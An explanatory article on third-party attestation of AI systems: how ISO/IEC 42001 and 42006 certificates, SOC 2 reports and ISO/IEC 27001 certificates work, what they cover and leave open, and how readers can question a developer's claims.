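# Third-party attestation of AI systems: what audits and certifications cover, and how a developer without any should say so

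## What a third-party attestation is, and who can issue one

A third-party attestation is a statement by an independent body that a company's procedures, a service, a product, a model or a single claim meets stated requirements. Manufacturers and laboratories have long relied on such statements. Companies that build or sell AI systems now publish them too, usually on a web page for customers vetting a supplier. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), which proposes independent audits of the leading AI developers, argues that AI systems still get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market and called the quality of what they sell unclear.

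### Four things on one web page

Holistic AI's *Trust Center* is a good example of such a page. The company sells software for governing AI systems and builds no models. As of August 2026, the page lists an information security certificate, an auditor's report, and the summary of a penetration test, in which outside specialists try to break into a company's systems. Near the top, the company describes its security programme as "independently audited". A hurried reader takes all of these to mean the same thing, that somebody checked and everything was fine.

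The certificate records a certification body's decision that the information security management system behind one Holistic AI platform meets a published standard. The auditor's report gives an opinion on the company's controls for security, availability, confidentiality and privacy, and a customer has to read it to learn what the auditor found. A penetration test shows what one set of testers could and could not break, and it doesn't need a standard to pass. The words "independently audited" are Holistic AI's own summary. The page also has an entry for UK data protection law marked "Compliant", with no assessor behind it, so this appears to be the company's judgement of itself.

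The certificate and the auditor's report concern how the company looks after data, so they don't show whether the platform's verdicts on its customers' AI systems are any good.

### The vocabulary of ISO/IEC 17000

The terms in this section come from *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary that two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, publish as ISO/IEC 17000. It defines conformity assessment as any demonstration that an object fulfils specified requirements. The object can be nearly anything, including a service, a design, a data set, a claim or a person. A specified requirement is a need or expectation that somebody has stated, in detail or in general terms.

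The requirement need not be demanding. Brundage and colleagues imagine a developer whose only claim is that it thought about safety before deploying its system. An auditor could confirm that claim, but people would learn little from it.

In an assessment, the assessor selects what to examine, gathers facts by testing, inspection or audit, reviews whether the evidence is adequate, and decides whether it shows that the object meets the requirements. If the decision is favourable, the next step is attestation, which means issuing a statement that the object has been shown to meet them. The issuer may then repeat parts of the assessment to keep the statement valid, which is called surveillance, and may suspend or withdraw the statement.

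A failed assessment produces no attestation, so the attestations on a company's page are all passes. A reader cannot tell from them how many assessments the company failed or abandoned.

ISO/IEC caution in the definition that a statement of conformity conveys assurance but is not in itself a contractual or other legal guarantee. If a certified company loses a customer's data, any claim the customer has must come from the contract or the law, not from the certificate alone.

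A third party is independent of the provider of the object being assessed and has no user's interest in that object. The first party provides the object or is the object. ISO/IEC include owners, investors and promoters in this group, along with any outsider who acts for the company under its control, so an internal audit by a hired consultant is still first-party work. The second party has a user's interest in the object. This group includes buyers, consumer groups and regulators who enforce consumer protection law.

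In this vocabulary, independence means freedom from someone else's control or authority, while impartiality means freedom from bias or conflicts of interest. An assessor can be independent without being fully impartial, for instance because it hopes the client will hire it again next year.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses "third party" less strictly, for anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. A reviewer from another department of the same company would meet this definition but not the ISO/IEC one. So when the assessor isn't named, readers can't tell from the phrase "third-party assessment" whether the assessor worked for a different employer.

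A **declaration** is a first-party attestation. **Certification** is a third-party attestation about anything other than an assessor. **Accreditation** is a third-party attestation that an assessor is competent, impartial and consistent in specific kinds of assessment. ISO and IEC have no term for a second-party attestation, such as a bank's letter stating that it has examined its AI supplier and is satisfied.

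Companies and journalists often confuse accreditation with certification. In June 2026 the American accreditation body ANAB accredited a laboratory at the chipmaker NVIDIA, as ANSI announced in *ANAB Accredits NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab* (2026). The laboratory inspects the safety of "physical AI", such as robots and autonomous systems. The accreditation covers the laboratory's fitness to inspect and does not certify any robot. The laboratory's clients build their systems with NVIDIA's own Halos technology, so a reader of its inspection reports still has reason to ask how independent it is of the products it inspects.

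"Conforms to" is a weaker claim than "certified to". ANSI's *Conformity Assessment in ISO Standards* explains that, under ISO's neutrality principle, its conformity assessment standards cannot require a third party and must be usable by suppliers, buyers and outside bodies. A company that says it conforms to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI within an organisation, may therefore have reached that conclusion alone.

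### Audit, evaluation and assurance

People in the field use these three words loosely, and some of them disagree about what they mean.

In an audit, auditors gather information about an object and judge the object against requirements the parties set beforehand. The UK government gives the example of the British Standards Institution, which sells audits of an AI system's algorithms, models and datasets to verify that the system performs as intended. The auditors measure bias by methods from a published technical standard, so another team could repeat the work.

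Evaluation is a wider term. Brundage and colleagues use it for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. They cite the tests that two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have run on new models before release. The testers found safety problems, and the developers dealt with them before releasing the models. This kind of evaluation can be useful without a pass mark, and it can end with only a description of what the model did under certain conditions, which would not count as an attestation.

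Assurance means both justified confidence and the work that produces it. Kim and colleagues tried out an assurance method on a tool that tags business documents in a large private firm and on another that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. The assessor interviews the people involved at each stage of a system's life, scores the system against a matrix of good practice, and writes a report recommending improvements. The evidence that the method works is still limited, because it consists of these two trials, which the researchers ran themselves, and interviews with six experts.

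Kim and colleagues also distinguish sharply between audits and assurance. They use "audit" for a review that looks for faults in a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment, and "assurance" for work throughout development that also covers processes and helps to fix problems. This distinction is hard to maintain, because ISO/IEC list management systems and processes among the things that auditors examine, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a developer's whole organisation, including how it makes decisions about safety. It seems better to treat audits and evaluations as two sources of assurance, and Kim and colleagues themselves call audits a major element of it.

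People can easily overestimate how much assurance an audit gives. Brundage and colleagues borrow the term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees, such as the absence of fraud, and the narrower job the auditor took on.

### The chain behind a certificate

Most certificates on company web pages mention ISO, which writes standards but does not certify anyone. A separate certification body examines the company against the standard and issues the certificate. ISO forbids the use of its logo in connection with certification.

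A national accreditation body (UKAS in the United Kingdom) can in turn examine the certification body. The standard it uses depends on the kind of assessor: ISO/IEC 17021-1 for bodies that certify management systems, ISO/IEC 17065 for those that certify products, and ISO/IEC 17025 for testing laboratories. When certificates for AI management systems were new, UKAS sent assessors to watch certification bodies at work in Britain, the United States, China and India, and by September 2025 seven of them were close to accreditation.

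Accreditation bodies review one another. According to UKAS's *International recognition and the global accreditation network*, a multinational team of more than ten evaluators reviews its policies and work every four years against another standard, ISO/IEC 17011, and spends at least a week on site. The last review ended in November 2024. European Accreditation, the regional group that oversees these reviews, undergoes a similar review on the same cycle, according to its page *Global ACI Recognition*. There is no higher authority, so the system ultimately relies on accreditation bodies inspecting and vouching for one another.

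Until the end of 2025, two organisations coordinated accreditation bodies worldwide, the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) for certification and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) for laboratories. Both ceased operations on 1 January 2026, and Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) replaced them. Global ACI runs a single Multilateral Recognition Arrangement, under which accreditation bodies that have passed peer evaluation treat one another's accreditations as equivalent. It does not certify companies or accredit certifiers itself. The Swiss Accreditation Service's *The accreditation network* gives the example of a Swiss test report, which authorities in South Korea or the United States can accept without testing again because of the arrangement. In January 2026 Global ACI had 126 accreditation bodies as full members, and its arrangement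 covered eleven kinds of assessor, none of them specific to AI. Certifiers of AI management come under the general heading of management systems.

The change matters to anyone reading a certificate in December 2026 because the old marks are still in use. Global ACI recognises the IAF and ILAC marks as equivalent to its own and expects their use to end around 1 January 2029, according to *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026), a letter to regulators from its chair, Brahim Houla, published by the Australian accreditation body NATA. An IAF mark on a current certificate therefore doesn't mean that the accreditation has lapsed. A missing mark may not indicate a problem either, because UKAS stopped taking new applications to use the IAF mark at the start of 2026 and told certification bodies to wait for its replacement.

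Houla's letter also includes a model clause for regulators and buyers that calls for accreditation "for the relevant standard and scope". This wording matters because a certification body may be accredited for information security but not for AI management, in which case its AI management certificates would lack the backing of accreditation.

Accreditation is voluntary in most countries, and ISO cautions that an unaccredited certification body is not necessarily disreputable. The ISO/IEC vocabulary does not require a body to be accredited before it issues a certificate. Much AI assurance work takes place outside the accreditation chain. The UK government considered accrediting AI assurance firms in 2025 and concluded that the market was too immature, with services too varied for general requirements. It also noted that none of the existing certifications of skill in AI assurance came from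 a UKAS-accredited organisation. A customer who receives a report from an AI assurance firm usually has to judge the firm without relying on accreditation.

### Five questions to ask of any attestation

1. **What object did the assessor examine?** OpenAI's *Trust Portal* opens by describing "our products" as certified, while the notice about its information security certificate names the API (the interface for software developers), ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. Anthropic likewise limits its list of credentials to commercial products and sends users of its consumer plans to a different page. Someone with a free account cannot assume that either list applies.

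2. **Against which criteria?** The auditor's report that OpenAI offers to customers deals with security, availability, confidentiality and privacy. A chatbot could give false or dangerous answers all day without touching any of the four.

3. **Who did it?** The answer should include the assessor's name, its relation to the company and any accreditation it holds for this work. OpenAI writes of "an independent third-party auditor" and Holistic AI of "our certification body". ISO's advice to anyone who needs to identify the certifier is to look at the certificate, or ask for a copy.

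4. **With what access and evidence?** An assessor may have read policies, interviewed staff, inspected records or run tests. For models, Brundage and colleagues distinguish black-box access, where the assessor can only send queries and see the outputs, from white-box access to the model's weights, training data and internal workings, with grades in between. "We found no problem" means less from an assessor who could see less.

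5. **For what date, period or version?** OpenAI's latest report covers 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026, so it cannot show how the controls worked in the autumn. For AI systems the interval can be much shorter. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer changes the model or the software around it, and they want every finding to carry the conditions under which it holds.

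The title of an attestation report can state much of its scope. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, has published an auditor's report on itself, METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025). The full title names the object (METR's production Inspect Action platform), the criterion (security) and the date (1 August 2025), and it limits the auditor's opinion on the controls to their design. The auditor's own report comes first in the document and is the place to look for who did the work and on what evidence. The assertion by METR's management that follows is a first-party statement, even though it appears inside an auditor's report. The audit did not cover the soundness of METR's tests of AI models, so the report is not evidence for or against it.

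## Certification of a company's AI management: ISO/IEC 42001

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, their standard for managing AI within an organisation, in December 2023. Several of the best-known AI developers now advertise a certificate against it. Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI can apply for certification, even a sole trader. The European edition, EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, dates from March 2026 and has the same text, so a certificate that cites it refers to the same requirements as one that cites the 2023 version.

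### What the standard requires

The certificate covers an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, procedures and records a company uses to run its AI work. The standard has the same clause structure as ISO's standards for quality and information security, and its full text is available in an identical Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which Schellman, a large certification body, explains one by one in *The ISO/IEC 42001 Certification Requirements Explained* (2024).

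The company starts by choosing which departments, locations, activities and AI systems its management system will cover, and it has a lot of freedom in setting this scope. Under the standard's definitions, if the organisation is part of a larger entity, "organization" means only the part inside the scope, and "top management" means the people who run that part. The AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* confirms that a single department can qualify. So when a certified company writes that its top management is committed to responsible AI, it may mean the managers of one department.

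Within the scope, top management issues an AI policy and assigns responsibilities. The company sets its own objectives for AI, decides what level of risk it will accept, assesses the risks to its objectives and chooses how to treat those risks. It also has to carry out an AI system impact assessment of what a system's use and foreseeable misuse could do to individuals, groups and society, and take the results into account in its risk assessment. A company that screens job applicants with AI might list a regulator's fine as a risk to itself and unfair rejection as an impact on applicants.

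The company has to repeat these assessments at planned intervals and after significant changes. It monitors how well its controls work and audits itself, and top management regularly reviews the results. According to Schellman, the internal auditors can be employees or outsiders, provided they don't run the management system. When anyone finds a nonconformity, meaning a failure to meet a requirement, the company has to correct it and look for the cause.

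An annex to the standard lists reference controls, the specific measures a company can use to do all this. DQS, a German certification body, says they cover AI policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the AI system life cycle, data, information for stakeholders, the use of AI systems, and relations with suppliers and customers. The company decides which controls it needs and records its choice in a statement of applicability, with reasons for leaving any out.

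Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* correctly states that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". Two certified companies can therefore have quite different safeguards, and a reader would need both companies' statements of applicability to see the difference.

### From the choice of scope to recertification

The scope statement should define which AI systems, components and roles (producing AI, providing it to others or using it) the certificate includes, according to a guide from BSI, the British Standards Institution. BSI warns that the scope of an information security certificate doesn't automatically extend to AI. Some large companies divide their AI work into several management systems. Oracle, for example, has separate certified systems for its cloud AI, health and life sciences services.

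Once the company has built its management system and audited it internally, it applies to a certification body, which works out the length of the audit from the system's size, complexity and maturity. In the first stage, the auditors review the documents and judge whether the company is ready. In the second, they interview staff and sample records to check whether the company does what the documents describe. DQS describes this stage as an on-site audit, although the rules for certifiers also allow remote work.

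Auditors grade nonconformities as major or minor. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers, the certifier must verify that the company has dealt with any major nonconformity before granting the certificate. For a minor one, the certifier only has to accept the company's plan for fixing it. A newly certified company can therefore still have minor nonconformities to fix. The people who decide whether to grant the certificate can't be the ones who carried out the audit.

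The certificate runs for three years. According to KPMG, the company has surveillance audits in the second and third years and a recertification audit in the fourth, which starts a new cycle. Surveillance audits are narrower than the initial audit. If the company stops meeting the requirements, the certifier can suspend the certificate, withdraw it or reduce its scope.

Initial certification can be quick for a company that already holds similar certificates. Gauthier and Leist report in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* that IBM completed certification for its Granite language models in under three months, with no nonconformities. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced that it had received its certificate in November 2024 and passed its first surveillance audit a year later without findings.

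### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds for certifiers

ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to bodies that certify management systems of any kind, but an auditor who can assess a factory's quality procedures may know nothing about machine learning. ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), adds rules specific to certifying AI management.

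Each auditor needs at least four years of full-time practical experience in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI systems. They also need 24 hours of training and recent practice in auditing management systems. The team as a whole must understand the technology within the client's scope, such as image recognition or fraud detection, but not every member has to be an expert in every kind of AI. If there are signs of serious harm to people, the team must be able to trace them to the part of the management system responsible.

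The leader of an audit team normally needs experience from at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Because few people had this experience when the standard was new, ISO/IEC allow three information security audits to count instead until the end of 2027.

Strict independence rules bar a certifier from advising its certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection" or "assessment", or outsource the certification work. It may visit a client beforehand, but only to settle the scope and judge readiness. This limit could be hard to keep in practice. Schellman offers to guide companies through "a gap assessment" before certification, and BSI sells a pre-certification assessment that identifies gaps. Both services could stay within the rules if the assessor reports what is missing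 without recommending how to fix it.

ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the certifier to ask before the audit whether the client will withhold anything, such as source code, raw data or records of how well its controls work. The certifier then decides whether it can do an adequate audit without this material. If not, the audit can't take place until the client arranges access. A company can therefore be certified without the auditors seeing its source code. The additional items that ISO/IEC 42006 requires on a certificate don't include a note of what the client withheld.

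ISO/IEC published these rules, ISO/IEC 42006, in July 2025, after AWS and Anthropic had received their first certificates, so they did not apply to those audits. Accreditation bodies have since begun using them. NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026) covers the clauses for certifiers seeking accreditation in India. In Britain, UKAS's *Celebrating a new milestone in responsible AI assurance* announces the end of a pilot programme and says that accreditation now uses both ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006.

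### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate against ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't show that any model is accurate, safe, fair or lawful, or even that the auditor tested one. Buyers can easily assume it does, partly because of how people promote the standard. ISO itself describes the aim as ensuring "responsible, ethical, transparent, and secure AI".

Certificates and certifiers state limits on what certification means. ISO/IEC 42006 requires every certificate to state that it doesn't authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. DQS says that certification is not equivalent to compliance with the EU AI Act, which sets requirements for individual AI systems. EY CertifyPoint (2023) warned more broadly, on a certificate for Google's energy management in Ireland, that the certificate gives no assurance about how well the company performs, because auditors work from samples. That warning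 concerns a different standard, but auditors of AI management also work from samples.

The management system has to cover testing. ISO/IEC name the validation and verification of algorithms among its concerns, and when Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate, it listed "rigorous testing and monitoring" among the key elements of the framework that the auditors had validated. On testing, though, the auditors validated only that Anthropic has a way of doing it, and the announcement contains no test results.

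Suppose a developer has a certified procedure for releasing models. A team tests each new model for dangerous capabilities, and a committee compares the results with limits the company has set. The auditor can check that the procedure exists, that the committee has the power to stop a release, and that the records for a sample of past releases are complete. The procedure could pass all these checks even if the tests were weak, the limits were lax, or the committee had seen a worrying result, accepted the risk and written down its reasons.

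An auditor could object to an absurd limit, but the standard contains no figure to compare it with. The AIQI Consortium adds that no widely adopted standard fully covers how consistently a model performs after retraining. To judge the model, a reader needs the test results, the version tested, the test conditions and the tester's name, none of which come with the certificate.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into office software, shows that a certificate need not be tied to a particular model. It was first certified in March 2025, when it ran only on OpenAI's models. By the 2026 audit it also offered Anthropic's Claude, as Neowin reported. The certification continued, and according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test* the auditor found no nonconformities and suggested no improvements. (Help Net Security calls this a recertification, though an audit after one year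 would normally be a surveillance audit.) This is proper, since a management system should be able to handle a change of model, but a customer can't tell from the certificate whether Copilot got better or worse when the models changed.

A supplier's certificate does not extend to its customers. AWS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* tells customers that they are not certified "by association". Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* says that a business seeking certification for its use of Copilot can draw on Microsoft's certificate but must hire an assessor to examine its own controls.

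### Which AI developers hold a certificate

In a 2026 article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, Anda Bologa names six large companies with ISO/IEC 42001 certification: AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM. Meta and xAI also train large models but are not on the list, which Bologa doesn't present as complete. The certified companies' own pages describe certifications with quite different scopes.

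| Company | What the company describes as covered | Certifier it names |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Our AI management system", in the words of Anthropic | Schellman |
| OpenAI | Consumer and business AI products and models, according to OpenAI's *Security & privacy* | None |
| Google | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app, according to Google Cloud | None |
| Microsoft | 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, according to Microsoft; Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot, in a separate announcement by Microsoft | Mastermind, for the second group |
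| Amazon | Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe, as AWS announced | Schellman |
| IBM | Granite language models, according to Gauthier and Leist | Schellman |

The entry for OpenAI needs care because the company does not consistently describe itself as certified. Its security page displays a badge that reads "ISO 42001 Certified", but the text describes the company as maintaining "an ISO/IEC 42001:2023 AI Management System", which a company can do without a certificate. The same page claims "certifications" for information security and privacy. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated in July, has no column for ISO/IEC 42001, and the introduction to its customer trust portal lists four other ISO standards but not this one.

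The badge and Bologa's article make it likely that OpenAI holds a certificate. The product pages may omit it because it covers the company's management rather than a particular service. Still, a customer who depends on the certificate should ask for a copy.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic's certificate covers its consumer products. The 2025 announcement describes the company's management system without limiting it to any products, while Anthropic lists the certificate among its credentials for commercial products. The Cloud Security Alliance's public *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives a date, 21 October 2025, but no scope.

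### Reading one scope statement

Automation Anywhere, which sells software for automating office work, publishes its certificate, issued by A-LIGN (2025). The certificate contains more detail than most developers' summaries, and readers can use it to work through the five questions from the previous section in turn.

1. What did the assessor examine? The object is the management system behind the AI-based products and services "delivered to AAI customers", AAI being the company. These include AI features in two named products, Automation 360 and Process Discovery, as well as AI agents. The scope also mentions the company's own models and those it reaches through Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

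This wording excludes products without AI. It also excludes AI that the company uses only internally, for instance to sort job applications, because the company doesn't deliver it to customers. The scope covers how Automation Anywhere manages outside models, not how their developers trained them. It also refers to hosting that the company manages, so a customer who runs the software on its own servers should ask whether the certificate applies there.

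2. Against which criteria? The certificate cites ISO/IEC 42001 and a statement of applicability. Without that second document, a customer knows that the company chose a set of controls but not which ones it left out.

3. Who did it? The certifier is A-LIGN Compliance and Security, a separate company. The certificate refers to the general standard for certifiers, with its number misprinted as "170201-1". The customer can ask A-LIGN which body accredited it, and check that the accreditation includes AI management.

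4. With what access and evidence? Certificates don't have to describe the evidence, so the customer would need the audit report. It is reasonable to ask for one, since Microsoft makes its own report on Copilot available through a portal.

5. For what date, period or version? A-LIGN made its decision on 21 October 2025. By December 2026 a surveillance audit should have followed, and the customer can ask for the result. The scope gives no version numbers for the models, so the certificate can't be tied to the behaviour of any one of them.

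### The case for the standard and the paperwork criticism

Supporters value the standard because it makes governance repeatable. A company has to give named people responsibility for AI, reassess risks when things change, and keep records that others can check. Without such a system, the care a company takes over a product might depend on who is in charge. Outside auditors also return every year for surveillance audits, unlike in a one-off review.

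There is some evidence for this view. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, an AI video company, told Bologa that standards had given the firm structure for managing AI risk, data security and privacy. Neowin reported that Microsoft's process for assessing AI risks had become more rigorous by the second audit. Both accounts come from companies that benefit from being seen to manage AI well, and neither compares the harm caused by certified and uncertified companies. They support the claim that certification can change how a company works, but they don't show whether its AI systems become safer.

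Critics argue that the standard rewards paperwork. E Com Security Solutions, which sells help with certification, advertises that it typically takes clients through the whole process, including the internal audit, in two weeks, and that every client has passed on the first attempt. This sales claim could be exaggerated, but if it is true, those companies' auditors can have seen very little of the management system in operation. A company could write a procedure for handling incidents in that time, but it probably wouldn't have had an incident to learn from.

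The AIQI Consortium also suggests that a new company may be able to obtain certification before it is fully operational, provided it can show that suitable policies, procedures and governance are in place. This makes sense for a start-up that wants to set up good habits early, but a customer might be surprised to learn that the certified management system had hardly been used.

The clean results that AWS, IBM and Microsoft announced are harder to interpret. The companies may have benefited from years of experience with similar audits, or the audits may not have been very demanding. Companies also have little reason to publicise a long list of findings, so the announcements are weak evidence of how often auditors find problems.

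The paperwork criticism seems strongest in a certificate's first year, when the auditors may have had little to examine beyond documents and a few early records. It is weaker after two surveillance audits, especially if the company has released new models since and can show what its procedures led it to change, delay or cancel. A buyer can ask for an example of such a decision, and a company whose management system affects what it does should be able to give one.

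## Security reports and AI agent certificates: SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and AIUC-1

Companies that buy AI services often ask how a supplier protects their data before they ask how it governs its AI. In the United States, the supplier typically answers with a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report, an accountant's opinion on its controls. Elsewhere, it more often has an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, based on the standard for managing information security. Both kinds of document predate today's chatbots. AIUC-1, which a start-up launched in 2025, is a certificate for AI agents, AI systems that take actions such as issuing refunds or changing records.

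### How a SOC 2 examination works

The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), a professional body for accountants, writes the rules for SOC 2, and only a licensed, independent accounting firm can sign a report. The firm assesses a company's controls against the AICPA's trust services criteria. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) lists five categories of criteria: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company chooses whether to add any others.

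The company's management writes a description of the system: the service, its software and infrastructure, the people who run it, the data it handles and the controls. Management also signs an assertion that the description is fair and the controls meet the criteria. Both are first-party statements. The accountant then interviews staff, watches them work, inspects records, repeats some of the company's checks, and gives an opinion on whether management is right.

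The criteria leave the choice of controls to the company. For example, the company has to authorise, test and approve changes to its software before they go live. One developer might have a second engineer review every change, while another relies on automatic tests and a manager's approval. The accountant has to judge whether the company's controls are good enough.

In a Type 1 report, an accountant gives an opinion on the design of the controls at a single date. METR's report on its testing platform, described earlier, is Type 1. A Type 2 report also covers how the controls operated over a period, often six months or a year, and lists the accountant's tests and their results.

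Suppose a company has a rule that employees who leave must lose access to customer data within a day. For a Type 1 report, the accountant would check that the rule exists and that the process for enforcing it makes sense. For a Type 2 report, the accountant would also compare the last workdays of people who left during the period the report covers with the dates their accounts were closed. A new company may only be able to get a Type 1 report, because it doesn't have these records yet.

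### Four possible opinions, and no certificate

An unqualified opinion, the best result, means that the accountant agrees with management in all important respects. A qualified opinion means that the accountant agrees except on a particular point, such as a failure to review who had access to the servers. An adverse opinion means that the problems are serious and widespread enough to make the description or the controls inadequate as a whole. A disclaimer means that the accountant couldn't get enough evidence to form an opinion.

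A report with an unqualified opinion can still list failures. The accountant may find that two departed employees kept their access for a week, record this as an exception, and conclude that other controls made up for it. A customer can only find such exceptions by reading the test results.

A SOC 2 examination results in an accountant's opinion, not a certificate, though companies often call themselves "SOC 2 certified". The accountant delivers the opinion even if it is adverse, so having a SOC 2 report does not mean that a company passed. The word "attestation" can add to the confusion because accountants use it for the whole engagement. Their attestation reports, unlike attestations in the ISO/IEC sense, may conclude that the company did not meet the requirements.

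A company can complete a SOC 2 examination and receive a qualified opinion, and announcements don't always mention the opinion. Trend Hunter's *DuploCloud Completes Its SOC 2 Type II Examination*, for example, reports the "successful completion" of an examination at a company that sells automation software. There is no reason to doubt that this opinion was clean, but a customer needs to see the report itself to know. Companies usually share the report only under a confidentiality agreement. Some also publish a SOC 3 report, which includes the opinion but leaves out the detailed tests.

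### What 25 clean samples can show

An accountant can't check everything that happened in a year, so they usually examine a sample. If a developer made 4,000 software changes and the accountant finds that 25 picked at random all had the required approval, that doesn't show that practically all 4,000 did.

Let *p* be the true share of changes that went live without approval. The chance that one randomly chosen change had approval is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all 25 did is (1 − *p*)^25. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean sample at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

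(1 − *p*)^25 = 0.05

1 − *p* = 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 0.887

*p* ≈ 0.113

The true failure rate could therefore be as high as about 11%, or some 450 unapproved changes in the year. If it were any higher, the accountant would get a clean sample less than one time in twenty. The 11% is an upper limit, and a rate of zero also fits the result. But the sample can easily miss lower rates that would still worry a customer. If 5% of changes lacked approval, a sample of 25 would come out clean about 28% of the time. The accountant would need 299 clean items to bring the upper limit down to 1%.

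The calculation assumes the accountant draws the sample at random from a complete list and can recognise a missing approval. If the company picks the items, or leaves emergency changes off the list, the 11% limit no longer holds.

Accountants can also test some controls directly. If the developer's software blocks every change that lacks approval, the accountant can inspect the settings and try to make an unapproved change, which may show more than checking 25 old records would. Sampling matters most for controls that depend on people remembering to do something.

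### How ISO/IEC 27001 differs

ISO/IEC 27001 has the same basic structure and three-year certification cycle as ISO/IEC 42001, but deals with risks to a company's information. The current edition, from 2022, lists 93 reference controls.

The five questions from the first section bring out the differences from SOC 2:

| Question | SOC 2 Type 2 report | ISO/IEC 27001 certificate |
|---|---|---|
| What object? | The controls of a system that management describes | The information security management system, within a scope the company sets |
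| Which criteria? | The AICPA's trust services criteria, for the categories the company chose | The clauses of the standard, with the controls in the statement of applicability |
| Who did it? | A licensed accounting firm | A certification body, which may or may not have accreditation |
| What evidence can a reader see? | The accountant's tests and results, including exceptions | Normally only the certificate, unless the company shares the audit report |
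| What date or period? | A period that has already ended | Up to three years from the decision, subject to surveillance audits |

A customer who wants detail will usually learn more from the SOC 2 report. The certificate is easier to obtain and shows that the company has a continuing programme, but it doesn't show which controls failed during the audit.

### What customers of an AI service can learn from them

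A law firm that uploads its clients' contracts to an AI service will want to know which of the supplier's employees can read the contracts. A SOC 2 report or ISO/IEC 27001 certification can give the firm some confidence that the supplier restricts access and reviews who has it. Change management matters too, because an engineer who could alter the live service without review could expose the contracts by mistake. The firm will also care about how the supplier encrypts, stores and deletes data. If the supplier trains its own models and includes them in the scope of the audit, the same controls help to protect the models from theft.

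Neither assessment requires anyone to check whether the model's answers are true. The assessors also don't have to test whether it can be made to help with fraud or could help somebody develop a weapon. A developer could review and log every change perfectly and still release a model that invents court cases.

The SOC 2 category "processing integrity" concerns whether a system processes data completely, accurately and on time, judged against the company's commitments. A company that includes this category might show that every uploaded contract reaches the model and that every answer goes back to the right user, but this would not make the answers correct. A company could commit to a measured level of accuracy and have an accountant examine its controls for achieving it, but a reader would have to find that commitment in the report rather than assume it from the category's name.

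Sensiba's *AI Accuracy* similarly states that SOC reports and security audits do not validate a model's accuracy or check it for bias. Sensiba is an accounting firm that sells its own service in this area, a report on "agreed-upon procedures". The accountant runs specific tests that the parties have agreed on and reports the findings without giving an overall opinion. Such a report can be useful if the tests are good, but the reader has to judge whether they are.

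In October 2026 the AICPA published draft SOC 2 criteria that address AI. Umesh reports that they deal with AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from), training data management and the risks of automated decisions. These are "points of focus", which help companies and accountants apply the criteria, and the accountant does not have to test each one. Comments are open until 15 January 2027. If the AICPA approves the draft, it will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, although companies may adopt it early. A SOC 2 report that a customer receives in December 2026 therefore uses the older criteria.

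Two other proposals concern the examination itself. In November the AICPA asked for comments on new criteria for management's description of the system, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026). Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* (2026) explains that the AICPA's Auditing Standards Board has also drafted stronger requirements on evidence and risk assessment, which could affect how accountants conduct the examination. The board had not issued a final standard by late August.

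### Inherited attestations

A small AI developer that rents its machines from a large cloud company might write on its website that it runs on "SOC 2 certified infrastructure". People sometimes call this an inherited attestation. The SOC 2 report covers the cloud company's controls, not the developer's. These include things like the locks on the data centre, the disposal of old disks and the software that separates tenants' data.

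The developer decides who has the password to its cloud account, what its code does with customers' prompts and how long it keeps them. If it leaves a database open to the internet, every customer's conversations could leak even if all of the host's controls work as intended. SOC 2 reports on cloud hosts often list "complementary user entity controls", which the host's customers must carry out for the host's controls to be effective, such as closing the accounts of people who leave. The host's report doesn't cover whether the developer has carried out any of them.

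A developer that commissions its own SOC 2 report can deal with the host in two ways. Under the carve-out method, management names the host in its description but leaves the host's controls out of the examination. Under the inclusive method, the accountant also examines the host's relevant controls, so the host has to cooperate and provide its own assertion. A large cloud company is unlikely to do this for every tenant, so most reports use the carve-out method, and a careful customer reads the host's report alongside the developer's. The developer can reasonably rely on the host's report for the data centre locks, as long as it doesn't present that report as its own.

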